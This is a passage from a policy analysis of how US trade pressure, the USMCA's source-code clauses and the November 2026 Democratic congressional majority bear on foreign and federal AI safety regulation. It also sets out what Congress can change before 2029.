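The same law would give American developers a reason to want foreign rules. If OpenAI had to pay for an independent audit before every release, it would prefer its French and Chinese competitors to pay for one too. Foreign regulators could also catch dangers that American auditors missed.

Warren (2026) made a similar argument to Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in March. Her example was Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which users had directed to make about three million sexualised images in January. The EU and Ireland opened investigations under laws that the administration had criticised, and Britain opened one under its Online Safety Act. Within days, Musk restricted the image tool to paying users. Warren concludes that tariff threats against these laws endanger Americans as well as foreigners, though American public anger may have influenced Musk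 as well as the investigations.

The letter also cites a December 2025 Telegraph report that Washington had pulled out of a technology deal with Britain because the Online Safety Act might apply to AI services. The Financial Times had attributed that month's suspension of the deal to other trade barriers. If The Telegraph was right, AI rules have played a larger part in American trade pressure than the rest of the public record suggests, though the rules in this case covered online content, not frontier safety.

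Penalizing other countries for requiring independent audits of AI would also make a US audit requirement harder to defend. USTR would have to explain why such a requirement was reasonable in the US but not in the EU, and developers opposed to the federal law would cite that explanation against it.

A pro-regulation government would therefore probably treat foreign rules differently by type. It would keep opposing digital taxes, face disagreement within its party over platform law, and tolerate AI safety rules that resembled its own. The remaining disputes would mostly be about details, such as whose auditors to recognize, which are much easier to negotiate than a demand to repeal the law.

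### Could the trade clauses bind the United States?

The ARTs are almost entirely one-sided on digital trade. In Malaysia's agreement, only Malaysia promises not to discriminate against the other side's digital services or demand source code from its companies. The only clear digital prohibition that binds both countries is the one on customs duties for electronic transmissions. Malaysia therefore could not use the agreement to challenge a US federal AI law.

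The USMCA's source-code article, by contrast, applies to all three members, including the United States. In a July 2026 letter to Greer, Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky warned that the agreement already limits source-code demands outside specific investigations, and that technology lobbyists wanted to use its scheduled review to stop governments from asking how model weights work (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). They believed this could limit or even bar federal and state AI regulation.

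The USMCA article poses only a limited legal danger to a federal law. It protects software owned by someone in another member country, so Google and OpenAI could not normally rely on it against their own government. The 2020 act that put the USMCA into American law also says that federal law prevails in a conflict and that only the US government can sue under the agreement in American courts.

Canada or Mexico could still take the United States to a dispute panel and withdraw trade benefits if it won. Canada would need a Canadian developer affected by the law, and its leading developer, Cohere, has not trained a model above the threshold used in American state laws. A federal law that treated all companies alike would apply mostly to American ones, so a discrimination complaint would be difficult.

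State laws are slightly more exposed, because the 2020 act lets the federal government ask a court to invalidate a state law that conflicts with the USMCA. Trump's Justice Department could try this against a state that demanded code from a Canadian developer. The argument would be weak against the Illinois audit, which relies mainly on documents.

Trade promises could hinder AI regulation more in Congress than in court. A lobbyist could tell undecided members that an audit bill would break an international agreement and invite Canadian retaliation. In November 2025, House Democrats Pramila Jayapal and Maggie Goodlander made a related complaint involving American platform bills. *Jayapal, Goodlander Urge USTR to Revise USMCA Provisions* (Office of Rep. Jayapal, 2025) says they wanted the government to revise or remove three USMCA provisions.

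### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). A later count in The Daily Beast's *Dems Pick First Target in Plot to Tear Trump’s Agenda Apart* gives 253 in the House. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

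In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question covered both frontier safety and electricity bills, so the result does not show how many voters wanted safety tests.

Democrats have several plans for AI at home. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models, and Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants a federal agency to oversee developers, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, opposes it but hopes for agreement on "addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's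 *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

Wyden, who will become chairman of the Finance Committee, wants to address tariffs, starting with those on Canada. According to Freedom Bunker, he introduced a bill in July to repeal Section 338 and Section 122, the law behind Trump's temporary global tariff. Repealing Section 338 would remove the fastest remaining way to impose tariffs in response to foreign digital rules. But the bill would not repeal Section 301, so USTR could still use it against a foreign AI law.

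Neither the AI plans nor the tariff plans include an explicit promise to protect foreign AI rules. Democrats are divided on technology companies in general. In January 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) accused Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, of filling his party's AI commission with members close to the industry. Warren's criticism of trade pressure therefore cannot be taken as the view of the whole majority. She sits on the Finance Committee, which handles tariffs, but Wyden will chair it.

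### What Congress can change before 2029

| Aim | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Question officials and developers under oath | A committee majority |
| End House inquiries into companies' contacts with foreign regulators | A committee chair's decision |
| Block a new trade representative | A Senate majority |
| Repeal Section 338 or restrict Section 301 | A law |
| Require safety tests for frontier models | A law |
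| Lift a visa ban or end an ART | Trump's decision, or possibly a law that forces it |
| Bring back a foreign rule | Nothing Congress can do |

Passing a law normally takes 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. On election night he promised vetoes, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Overriding a veto takes the votes of 67 senators and 290 representatives. By The Daily Beast's count, that would require 13 Republican senators and 37 House Republicans even if every Democrat voted to override.

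Earlier votes on the Canadian tariffs suggest how hard that would be. According to Freedom Bunker, four Republican senators voted against those tariffs in April 2025, and six House Republicans did in February 2026. Of the four senators, Susan Collins lost her seat and Mitch McConnell is retiring. Wyden hopes that anger over prices will lead more Republicans to vote against the tariffs. Even if it does, Republicans who vote to make Canadian cement cheaper might not want to defend a European AI law.

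A federal safety law has a somewhat better chance if Democrats attach it to something Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill. National Law Review lists the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act among the bipartisan proposals that the Senate's 60-vote rule favours. If the US had a federal testing requirement, USTR could still attack a foreign one, but the attack would be much harder to justify.

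Congressional oversight doesn't require the president's signature and could begin in January. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. They could also ask Greer under oath whether he has discussed foreign AI laws with those companies. Warren and Schakowsky asked him similar questions in July. His answers would give foreign governments better evidence of whether they face a real threat.

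Trump can open a Section 301 case without a vote in Congress. If the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened one against a foreign AI law in mid-2027, it could reach a decision by mid-2028 and impose tariffs before Trump left office. A foreign government could pass its law now and delay its requirements until 2029, in the hope of a friendlier president. This would offer only limited protection, because USTR opened its case against France's digital tax before the tax became law.
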